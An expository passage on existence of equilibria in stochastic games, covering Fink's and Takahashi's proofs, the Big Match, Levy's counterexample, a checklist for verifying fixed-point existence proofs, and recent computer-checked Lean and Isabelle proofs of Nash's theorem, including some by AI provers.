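Never moving but planning to take the worse job (a = b = 0) gives a payoff of 1. Moving at once and taking the better job (a = b = 1) also gives 1. But with d = 0.8, the mixture halfway between them (a = b = 1/2) gives only 0.8. If a strategy only had to be optimal from home, the set of best responses would not be convex, and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

Fink's definition excludes a = b = 0, because taking the worse job in the other town is a mistake even if the worker never goes there. The best responses are then all pairs with b = 1, which form a convex set. In general, once the numbers v(s) are fixed, the expression to maximise in each state is linear in the player's probabilities in that state, so its maximisers form a convex set. The set of best responses is the product of these sets over all states.

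Kakutani's theorem also requires the best responses to have a closed graph. To prove this, suppose that the profiles x_n tend to x. The corresponding lists of best attainable values are bounded, so they have convergent subsequences. Let w be the limit of any one of these. Taking limits in the equation for v shows that w satisfies the equation for x. By Banach's theorem that equation has only one solution, so w is the list of best attainable values against x. These values therefore vary continuously with the profile, and a limit of best responses still attains the maximum in every state.

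At a fixed point, each player's strategy attains the maximum in every state, given the others' strategies. As in Shapley's proof, applying this one-period result repeatedly extends it to the whole game, so no player can gain by switching strategies, even to one that depends on past play. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle. Fink's proof also allows each player to have a different discount factor.

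Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, applies a fixed-point theorem to values and strategies together. The map takes continuation values v and strategies x to all pairs (w, y) in which w lists the most each player can get against x in each one-period game with continuation values v, and each player's strategy in y attains that maximum. The map need not be a contraction, but the values must stay in a bounded set. In Takahashi's game, payoffs add up over the periods and the game stops after each period with a probability of at least p₀ > 0, which has much the same effect as discounting. If no payoff exceeds N in absolute value and every continuation value lies between −A and A, the new values are at most N + (1 − p₀)A in absolute value. This is at most A when A ≥ N/p₀, so the new values also lie between −A and A. Because players may have infinite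 compact action sets, Takahashi uses the fixed-point theorem of Fan and Glicksberg.

### The Big Match

Both proofs work only if d is below 1. A game that Dean Gillette published in 1957, now called the Big Match, shows what can go wrong when players care about the distant future as much as the present. The table again shows the first player's payoffs, and the second player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

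| | Second player: L | Second player: R |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: end** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| **First player: continue** | 0, and the game goes on | 1, and the game goes on |

With a discount factor d, the value is 1/2. To check this, put 1/2 in the Shapley equation. Ending pays 1 against L and 0 against R, and continuing pays d/2 against L and 1 − d/2 against R. If the first player ends the game with probability x, L and R give the same payoff when

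x + (1 − x)d/2 = (1 − x)(1 − d/2),

which gives x = (1 − d)/(2 − d) and a payoff of 1/2. The second player's optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin in every period, whatever d is.

The first player ends the game with probability 1/3 for d = 0.5, about 0.09 for d = 0.9 and about 0.01 for d = 0.99. This probability tends to 0 as d tends to 1, so the limit strategy never ends the game. The limit strategy guarantees the first player only 0, because the second player can choose L forever and hold the first player's payoff to 0 in every period.

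Stopping just short of the limit does not help either. Against an opponent who always chooses R, the first player's payoff is

(1 − x)(1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − x)).

A player who uses the optimal x for d = 0.99 when d is 0.9999 gets only about 0.01. For any fixed x above 0, the payoff tends to 0 as d tends to 1, because the game is sure to end in the bad cell eventually.

For every d below 1, this payoff is a continuous function of x. If players care only about the long-run average payoff, it is 1 at x = 0 and 0 for every x > 0. Because of this jump, the best-response correspondence no longer has a closed graph. If x is positive, however small, the second player's best response is to choose R forever, but then the first player should never end the game. If x = 0, the second player's best response is to choose L forever, but then the first player should end the game. There is therefore no equilibrium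 in stationary strategies.

Letting the probability depend on the date does not help either. Suppose the first player ends the game in period t with probability x_t, whatever has happened before. If these probabilities make the game certain to end, the second player chooses R forever and the first player gets 0. Otherwise, there is a date after which the chance that the game will still end is below 1%. The second player chooses R until then and L afterwards, so the first player's long-run average is below 0.01.

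David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that the first player can do far better by using the opponent's past choices. Let m be the number of times the second player has chosen R minus the number of times they have chosen L, and let M be a fixed whole number. The strategy ends the game with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

For M = 9, the probability of ending the game is 1/100 in the first period. If the opponent often chooses R, the first player earns well, m rises and the probability falls. If the opponent often chooses L, the probability rises, and it reaches 1 when the opponent has chosen L nine more times than R.

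Renault's version of the proof gives the game a score, which is 1/2 while the game goes on, 1 once it has ended well and 0 once it has ended badly. The claim is that, at every date, the expected score is at least M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9. After the first period the strategy continues as if M were 8 (if the opponent chose L) or 10 (if the opponent chose R). Assume that the claim holds for these with one period fewer to go, so that their guarantees are 4/9 and 5/11. The two cases then give

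L: 1/100 + (99/100)(4/9) = 0.45,
R: (99/100)(5/11) = 0.45.

The same calculation works for every M, and the claim follows by induction on the number of periods. The score gives a bound on the payoff because, while the game goes on, the first player earns 1 for every R, and the number of Ls never exceeds the number of Rs by more than M. The average payoff over T periods is therefore at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). Choosing M large and then T large enough brings this bound as close to 1/2 as we like.

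According to *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, the first player can come arbitrarily close to the optimum with a strategy that uses the date and a single bit of memory, but a strategy that uses only the date or only a finite memory is worthless.

### Equilibria for patient players

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) that the values of every finite two-player zero-sum game converge as d tends to 1, and that the average payoffs of longer and longer finite games converge to the same limit. In the snowball fight the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − d)), which tends to 1. A patient runner can get close to 1 with the stationary strategy of running with a small fixed probability in each period. The runner has no optimal strategy in the limit, because never running gives 0 if the hunter always waits.

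A limit of values does not tell the players what to do if they don't know exactly how long the game will last. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, and for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that is within ε of optimal in all sufficiently long games and for all d sufficiently close to 1. In each period, the player uses a stationary strategy that is optimal for an imaginary discount factor. The player raises this factor after high payoffs, becoming more patient, and lowers it after low payoffs. In the Big Match, a higher factor means a smaller probability of ending the game, so this strategy reacts in the same direction as Blackwell and Ferguson's. It requires the players to observe the payoffs, as *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) points out, whereas with discounting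 the past is irrelevant.

When the players' interests are not directly opposed, the corresponding concept is a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a list of payoffs, one for each player, such that for every ε > 0 some profile is an epsilon-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games and gives payoffs within ε of the list. Fink's theorem gives a stationary equilibrium for every d below 1, and these equilibria converge along some sequence of d tending to 1. But their limit need not be an equilibrium, as the Big Match shows. According to *The Modified Stochastic Games* (2017), the discounted equilibria can still be used to build a more complicated epsilon-equilibrium in some classes of games.

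Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Eilon Solan had proved existence in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, in which only one state can ever be left. The Big Match is an absorbing game because play is effectively over once the first player chooses to end it.

Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, extended this to any number of players under additional conditions. All players must get 0 until the game ends and a positive payoff when it does. The action profiles that are certain to keep the game going fall into connected groups, where two profiles are linked if they differ in only one player's action. The last condition is that no group is rectangular, where a rectangular group contains every combination of the actions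 that appear in it.

For example, suppose each player can press a button or not, and the game ends when at least two players press. The profiles in which nobody or exactly one player presses keep the game going, and they form one group. This group is not rectangular, because each player presses in one of its profiles but it excludes the profile in which all players press. The theorem therefore covers this game. If a single press ends the game, the only profile that keeps it going is the one in which nobody presses. A single profile is rectangular, so the theorem does not apply.

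The proof works backwards with an update map f instead of looking for a fixed point. Suppose the players expect the payoffs w if the game is still going after a block of periods. Solan and Vieille construct an epsilon-equilibrium for that block, with a positive probability of ending the game, and let f(w) be approximately its payoffs. They start from a payoff of 1 for everyone, an upper bound on the game's payoffs, and apply f a finite number of times. The players then play the resulting blocks in the reverse of the order in which they were constructed. Threats of punishment deter players from departing from the plan.

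According to Neyman, it was still unknown in 2026 whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. If a mediator can send the players private messages in every period, then every finite stochastic game has an approximate equilibrium for patient players.

### A continuum of states

Even with discounting, Fink's theorem requires finitely or countably many states. In many economic models the state is a stock of capital or fish, which can take any value in an interval. A stationary strategy must then specify how to play at every value in that interval. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that such games may have no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

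In Levy's example, a state contains an infinite sequence of signs y = (y₀, y₁, y₂, ...), each +1 or −1. One player moves in each period and chooses L or R. If the game continues, the first sign drops out and the next player moves in the state (y₁, y₂, ...). Let ℓ be the probability that the next player chooses L.

- If y₀ = +1, L is worth ℓ to the current player, and R is worth 0.3 and ends the game.
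- If y₀ = −1, L is worth 0.7 and ends the game, and R is worth ℓ.

So when the next player's choice is certain, a player with the sign +1 wants to match it, and a player with the sign −1 wants to do the opposite.

Suppose there is a stationary equilibrium. Then its players almost never mix. If the next player's choice is certain, the current player has a strict preference and does not mix, so a state with mixing can only lead to another state with mixing. Each state has two possible predecessors, which differ in their first sign. Since ℓ is always above 0.3 or below 0.7, the player in at least one of the two has a strict preference and does not mix. Now let fair coin tosses pick the signs, and let m be the probability of a state with mixing. Each predecessor accounts for half of a state's probability, and at most one of them has mixing, so the states that follow a state with mixing have probability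 2m. These states also have mixing, so 2m ≤ m, and m = 0.

If L counts as +1 and R as −1, the action in state y is y₀ times the action in the next state, which is y₁ times the action in the state after that, and so on. Changing any single sign in y therefore reverses the action, and swapping two signs leaves it unchanged, because a swap changes either no signs or two. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event has probability 0 or 1 if it depends only on independent tosses of the same coin and is unaffected by swapping finitely many of them. So the player would have to choose L with probability 0 or 1. But changing the first sign turns every L into an R and every R into an L, so that probability must be 1/2, a contradiction.

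As described, the example needs a new player in every period. Levy instead uses a finite number of players who take turns. There are so many of them that a player's next turn, after discounting, hardly matters.

The closed-graph condition is again the one that fails. The set of stationary strategies is compact if we define convergence as convergence of average behaviour over every fixed set of states. Let x_n be the profile in which the player in state y chooses L exactly when y_n = +1. As n grows, x_n tends to the profile in which everyone tosses a fair coin, because y_n is +1 in about half of the states in any fixed set. The best response to x_n is L exactly when y₀ and y_{n+1} are equal, so the best responses also tend to a fair coin toss. But the best response to a fair coin toss is L in every state, since 1/2 is above 0.3 and below 0.7.

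An equilibrium does exist if the players can remember where the game began. The first player plans to choose L. Each later player plans the same choice as the player before them if that player's sign was +1, and the opposite choice if it was −1. Each plan is then optimal given the next player's plan. No stationary strategy can reproduce this, because two starting states can lead to the same later state with different plans.

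Noise in the transitions restores approximate equilibria. Suppose one fixed distribution over the states gives positive probability to every set that the next state can fall in with positive probability, from any state and under any actions. Levy cites a theorem that such games have stationary epsilon-equilibria for every positive epsilon. Exact stationary equilibria exist only in special classes, according to *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022).

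Levy's 2013 paper also presented an example with noise of this kind and no exact stationary equilibrium, built on the game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a loop. For each equilibrium on the loop, the construction needed a slightly changed game whose equilibria were all far from that one. Andrew McLennan found the error by proving that no game can meet these requirements. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) replaced the example with a new one by Levy.

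In the new example the state is a number t between 0 and 1. Each period the game moves to a random point between t and 1, or straight to 1, where all payoffs are 0 from then on. Let W(t) be the pair of expected payoffs to C and D, two of the eight players, from states above t. In a stationary equilibrium, the other players' responses to W(t) push this pair further from (0, 0) as t increases. But W(1) must be (0, 0), because all payoffs there are 0, so W would have to be (0, 0) everywhere. That is impossible, because C and D never both get 0 in a state below 1. To ensure that two of the other players are almost never indifferent, Levy makes their payoffs depend on t through a function as jagged as the path of a particle in Brownian motion. The game has no stationary equilibrium for any positive discount factor, although its payoffs are continuous and its set of states is compact.

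## Checking an existence proof

Checking an existence proof starts with writing down its set, its map and the theorem it cites. The next step is to go through these six checks in order, since each relies on the ones above it.

| | Check | Symptoms of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The set is non-empty, compact and convex, and "compact" and "continuous" refer to the same notion of convergence. | Nobody names a point of the set. Its definition contains a strict inequality, such as "all prices above 0", or sets no upper limit. |
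| 2 | The map sends every point of the set into the set. | The proof tests only the corners. A share or a probability comes out above 1 or below 0. |
| 3 | The map is continuous, or the correspondence has a closed graph, at every point, including the boundary. | The map divides by something that can be 0, has different formulas for different cases, or involves the words "choose any". |
| 4 | If the proof uses a correspondence, every image is non-empty and convex. | The proof maximises over a set that may be empty. Two choices are equally good, but a mixture of them is worse. |
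| 5 | Every fixed point is an equilibrium. | The proof shows only that every equilibrium is a fixed point. |
| 6 | The fixed point is one we want. | An uninteresting point, such as an extinct population, meets all the conditions. The fixed point depends on a bound that the proof introduced. |

A symptom is a reason to check the proof more closely, but the proof may still be correct. Nash's 1951 map, for example, uses different formulas for strategies with and without a gain, but the formulas agree when the gain is zero, so the map is continuous.

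### Errors in the set, the map and the last step

A set can be empty even if its definition looks reasonable. If three partners split a profit and each must get at least 40%, the set of allowed divisions is bounded, closed and convex, but empty.

The statement of the theorem can also be wrong. Kiruta's entry *Kakutani theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics requires X to be non-empty and compact but omits the word "convex". A quarter turn of a circle meets every condition in the entry, since each image is a single point, but has no fixed point, so the theorem is false as printed. Wilkins (2018), in *MA3486—Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, gives the correct version, with a convex X.

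Continuity often fails at a single boundary point. Suppose two firms spend x and y on advertising, both between 0 and 1, and split a market worth 1 in proportion to their spending. The first firm earns

x/(x + y) − x.

This payoff is built from continuous functions, but the fraction is undefined at x = y = 0. No value there would make it continuous, because the first firm's share is 1 whenever only it advertises and 0 whenever only the other firm does. A proof that relies on continuous payoffs therefore fails at that corner of the square.

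The proof works if each firm must spend at least 0.01. The payoffs are then continuous, and concave in each firm's own spending, so an equilibrium exists. The equilibrium is x = y = 1/4. Neither firm would spend less than 0.01 if it could, so this is also an equilibrium of the original game.

The fifth check catches proofs that have the implication the wrong way round. Suppose all payoffs are positive, and a map multiplies the probability of each pure strategy a by its relative success:

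x′(a) = x(a) · U(a)/U,

where U(a) is the payoff from switching to a and U is the player's current payoff. The new probabilities sum to 1, and the map is continuous. It leaves every equilibrium in place, because all strategies in use then earn exactly U. But it also leaves every pure profile in place, because a strategy with probability 0 stays at 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, with 4 added to every payoff to make them positive, deny–deny is a fixed point, although either suspect would gain by confessing. Brouwer's theorem does apply to this map, but the fixed point it guarantees may be worthless. Nash's map avoids the problem by adding the gain instead of multiplying, so an unused strategy with a gain gets a positive probability.

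### "Pick any best response"

Here is a short proof of Nash's theorem:

> Every player has a best response to every profile. Let f send each profile to a profile of best responses, choosing any one if there are several. The set of mixed-strategy profiles is compact and convex, so f has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. This fixed point is an equilibrium.

The set meets the theorem's conditions, f maps it into itself, and every fixed point of f is an equilibrium. But f is not continuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. In matching pennies, the first player's best response jumps from tails to heads as the second player's probability of heads passes 1/2.

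Despite the jump, f has a fixed point only if both players break ties with a fair coin. With any other tie-breaking rule, f moves the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), and no other profile can be a fixed point, so the claim that f has one is false.

We can also detect the error without looking for the jump. Suppose the players always settle ties with a pure strategy, which the proof allows. Then every value of f is a pure profile, so the fixed point would be an equilibrium in pure strategies. The argument would prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, but matching pennies has none. Trying a proof on a game whose equilibria we know is often the quickest way to detect an error, though it may not show which step is wrong.

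The conclusion that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies is true, and the proof is easy to repair with Kakutani's theorem, as in Nash's 1950 note.

### A false proof with true fixed points

The next argument is even shorter:

> The function f(x) = 5x(1 − x) is continuous on [0, 1], so it has a fixed point there by Brouwer's theorem.

The second check fails, because f(1/2) = 1.25. Testing the ends of the interval does not reveal this, since f(0) and f(1) are both 0. (Testing the corners is enough for a map that preserves averages, as a step of a Markov chain does, because every other point of a simplex is an average of the corners.)

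Yet f has two fixed points in [0, 1], since it sends 0 to 0 and 0.8 to 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8. The proof's conclusion is therefore true, even though the proof is wrong. The same proof would apply word for word to 5x(1 − x) + 1.1, where its conclusion is false. This function is also continuous on [0, 1], but all its values there are at least 1.1, so it has no fixed point in the interval. A failed check therefore shows only that the proof does not support its conclusion. To show that there is no equilibrium, we need a separate argument, such as the one for matching pennies in pure strategies.

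If f describes a population as a share of some maximum, the failed check also means the model is faulty, because a population of 1/2 would grow to 1.25 in one year and fall to about −1.56 in the next.

Choosing a smaller interval around 0.8 does not repair the proof. The slope of f at 0.8 is −3, so f sends nearby points about three times as far from 0.8, on the other side. Changing the map does work. Let

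h(x) = (3x + f(x))/4 = 2x − 1.25x².

The functions h and f have the same fixed points. On [1/2, 1], h rises from 0.6875 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.75, so it maps this interval into itself. Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point between 1/2 and 1. This also settles the sixth check, because the interval excludes the fixed point at 0.

### Computer-checked proofs

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. To use Brouwer's theorem in either one, we have to prove each of its conditions separately. *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* in Lean Eval, a public collection of theorems that tests mainly AI systems on writing Lean proofs, lists these conditions. The argument about 5x(1 − x) would fail at the self-map condition, and the step "pick any best response" would fail at the continuity condition.

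Lyu and Li, whose Lean proof of Nash's theorem appeared in July 2026, derive Brouwer's theorem from a combinatorial theorem of Herbert Scarf's instead of Sperner's lemma. The Scarf part alone takes 2,600 of the 4,768 lines. It does not cut the simplex into smaller ones. Instead, it ranks the points of a grid once for each coordinate, with a fixed rule for ties:

1. Let C be a set of coordinates. A group of grid points is dominant for C if no grid point beats the group's lowest member in every one of C's rankings. A room is a dominant group with as many points as C has coordinates.
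2. Give each grid point x a colour i for which f does not lower the i-th coordinate. (The colouring for Sperner's lemma used coordinates that f does not raise.) Scarf's theorem then gives an odd number of rooms whose points have exactly the colours in C, once each.
3. On a grid with steps of 1/t and n coordinates, any two points in a room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/t in each coordinate, and their coordinates outside C are below (n + 1)/t.
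4. As t grows, some subsequence of these rooms has the same C and shrinks to a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0, so those in C sum to 1. By continuity, f does not lower any coordinate of z in C. The coordinates of f(z) also sum to 1, so f(z) = z.

To handle the boundary case in which a player's block of coordinates in the large simplex sums to 0, Lyu and Li first move the point towards the uniform distribution.

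How far they move it matters. Let E send a profile to the large simplex and let R bring it back. For a continuous self-map f of the profiles, Brouwer's theorem gives a point y with y = E(f(R(y))). Applying R to both sides gives

R(y) = R(E(f(R(y)))) = f(R(y)),

so R(y) is a fixed point of f. The last equality requires that R(E(x)) = x for every profile x, which would fail if R always moved points by a fixed fraction. Suppose that fraction is a tenth. In matching pennies, E sends the profile p = 1, q = 1/2 to (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25). Moving this point a tenth of the way to the uniform distribution gives (0.475, 0.025, 0.25, 0.25), and dividing by the sums gives p = 0.95 instead of 1. Lyu and Li therefore make the move depend on how far a block falls short of its normal weight. The move is zero at every point E(x), positive wherever a block sums to 0, and continuous in between.

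Lean also lets authors assume extra axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof should be. To rule this out, Lyu and Li list the axioms behind 16 of their results in *Game Theory Formalization in Lean*. Those results rely on only three axioms, all standard in Lean, and a second program rechecks the proofs.

Slightly earlier, on 7 May 2026, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published an Isabelle proof of Nash's theorem that also uses Brouwer's theorem, in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*. They had help from the AI system Codex, and Isabelle checked the result. Their work also covers two kinds of game in which a pure equilibrium can be shown to exist without a fixed-point theorem. In one kind, every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In the other, a single function of the profile rises whenever a player gains by switching alone, so a profile where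 it is highest is an equilibrium.

AI systems have since written such proofs. According to Lean Eval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, ByteDance's Seed Prover proved the theorem on 25 May 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover on 28 May, Harmonic's Aristotle on 29 May and an unnamed model on 2 June. Lean Eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* lists proofs by the same four systems, dated between 26 May and 1 June.

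Kakutani's theorem was not in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, when Lean Eval added *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* to its collection. A search for the name found only an unrelated theorem. Kakutani's theorem now has a Lean proof outside Mathlib. Lean Eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* credits Axiom Prover, a system from Axiom Math, with 264 theorems submitted between 29 August and 15 October 2026, including those of Kakutani, Brouwer, Schauder and Nash.

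### What a proof checker cannot settle

A proof checker verifies that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe the game they have in mind.

In Lyu and Li's version, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution by definition, so the reader mainly has to check the formula for expected payoffs and the definition of an equilibrium, which take only a few lines. In the statement on Lean Eval, the equilibrium σ is declared only as an assignment of a real number to every pure strategy of every player, so the definition of a Nash equilibrium has to require that these numbers are probabilities.

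If the definition didn't require each player's probabilities to sum to 1, the theorem would be almost trivial. An expected payoff is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by one number from every player. If all the numbers in σ are 0, a player who switches alone still gets 0, because the other players' numbers are 0. So σ = 0 would count as an equilibrium in every game with two or more players. Lean would accept this proof, but the theorem would not establish anything about real games.

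Worked examples help catch such errors. Ramos and colleagues prove in Isabelle that matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, and also work through the prisoner's dilemma and rock, paper, scissors. A faulty definition of equilibrium would probably give a wrong answer in at least one of these games.

Formal statements can differ slightly from the textbook version. In Lean Eval's version of Kakutani's theorem, F is a correspondence on the whole space and must be upper hemicontinuous everywhere, while the other conditions apply only on the set K. This is harmless, because we can extend a correspondence defined only on K by letting F(x) be the empty set outside K. The extension is still upper hemicontinuous since K is closed, but a user has to notice that it is needed.

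The checker does not check explanations written next to the formal statement, so they can contain errors. Lean Eval's notes on Nash's theorem, for example, swap the methods of the 1950 and 1951 papers, as mentioned earlier, and wrongly call the 1951 map a "best-response function".

A formal proof also covers only the games in its statement. Lyu and Li's theorem is about finite games, so for a game with a continuous range of actions it implies only that each finite grid version has an equilibrium. The continuous game itself may have none, as in the Sion–Wolfe game.

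A checked proof also depends on the version of the library it uses. In the online discussion *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) wanted to reuse an older Lean proof of the theorem for game theory but could not get it to compile. The proof's author replied that it had broken when the project moved to a newer version of Mathlib. A subtler problem can arise when a statement still compiles but means something different because a definition it relies on has changed. Lean Eval fixes the exact library versions for each proof and tests that its statements compile with every version it supports, but these tests do not check whether the statements keep the same meaning between versions.
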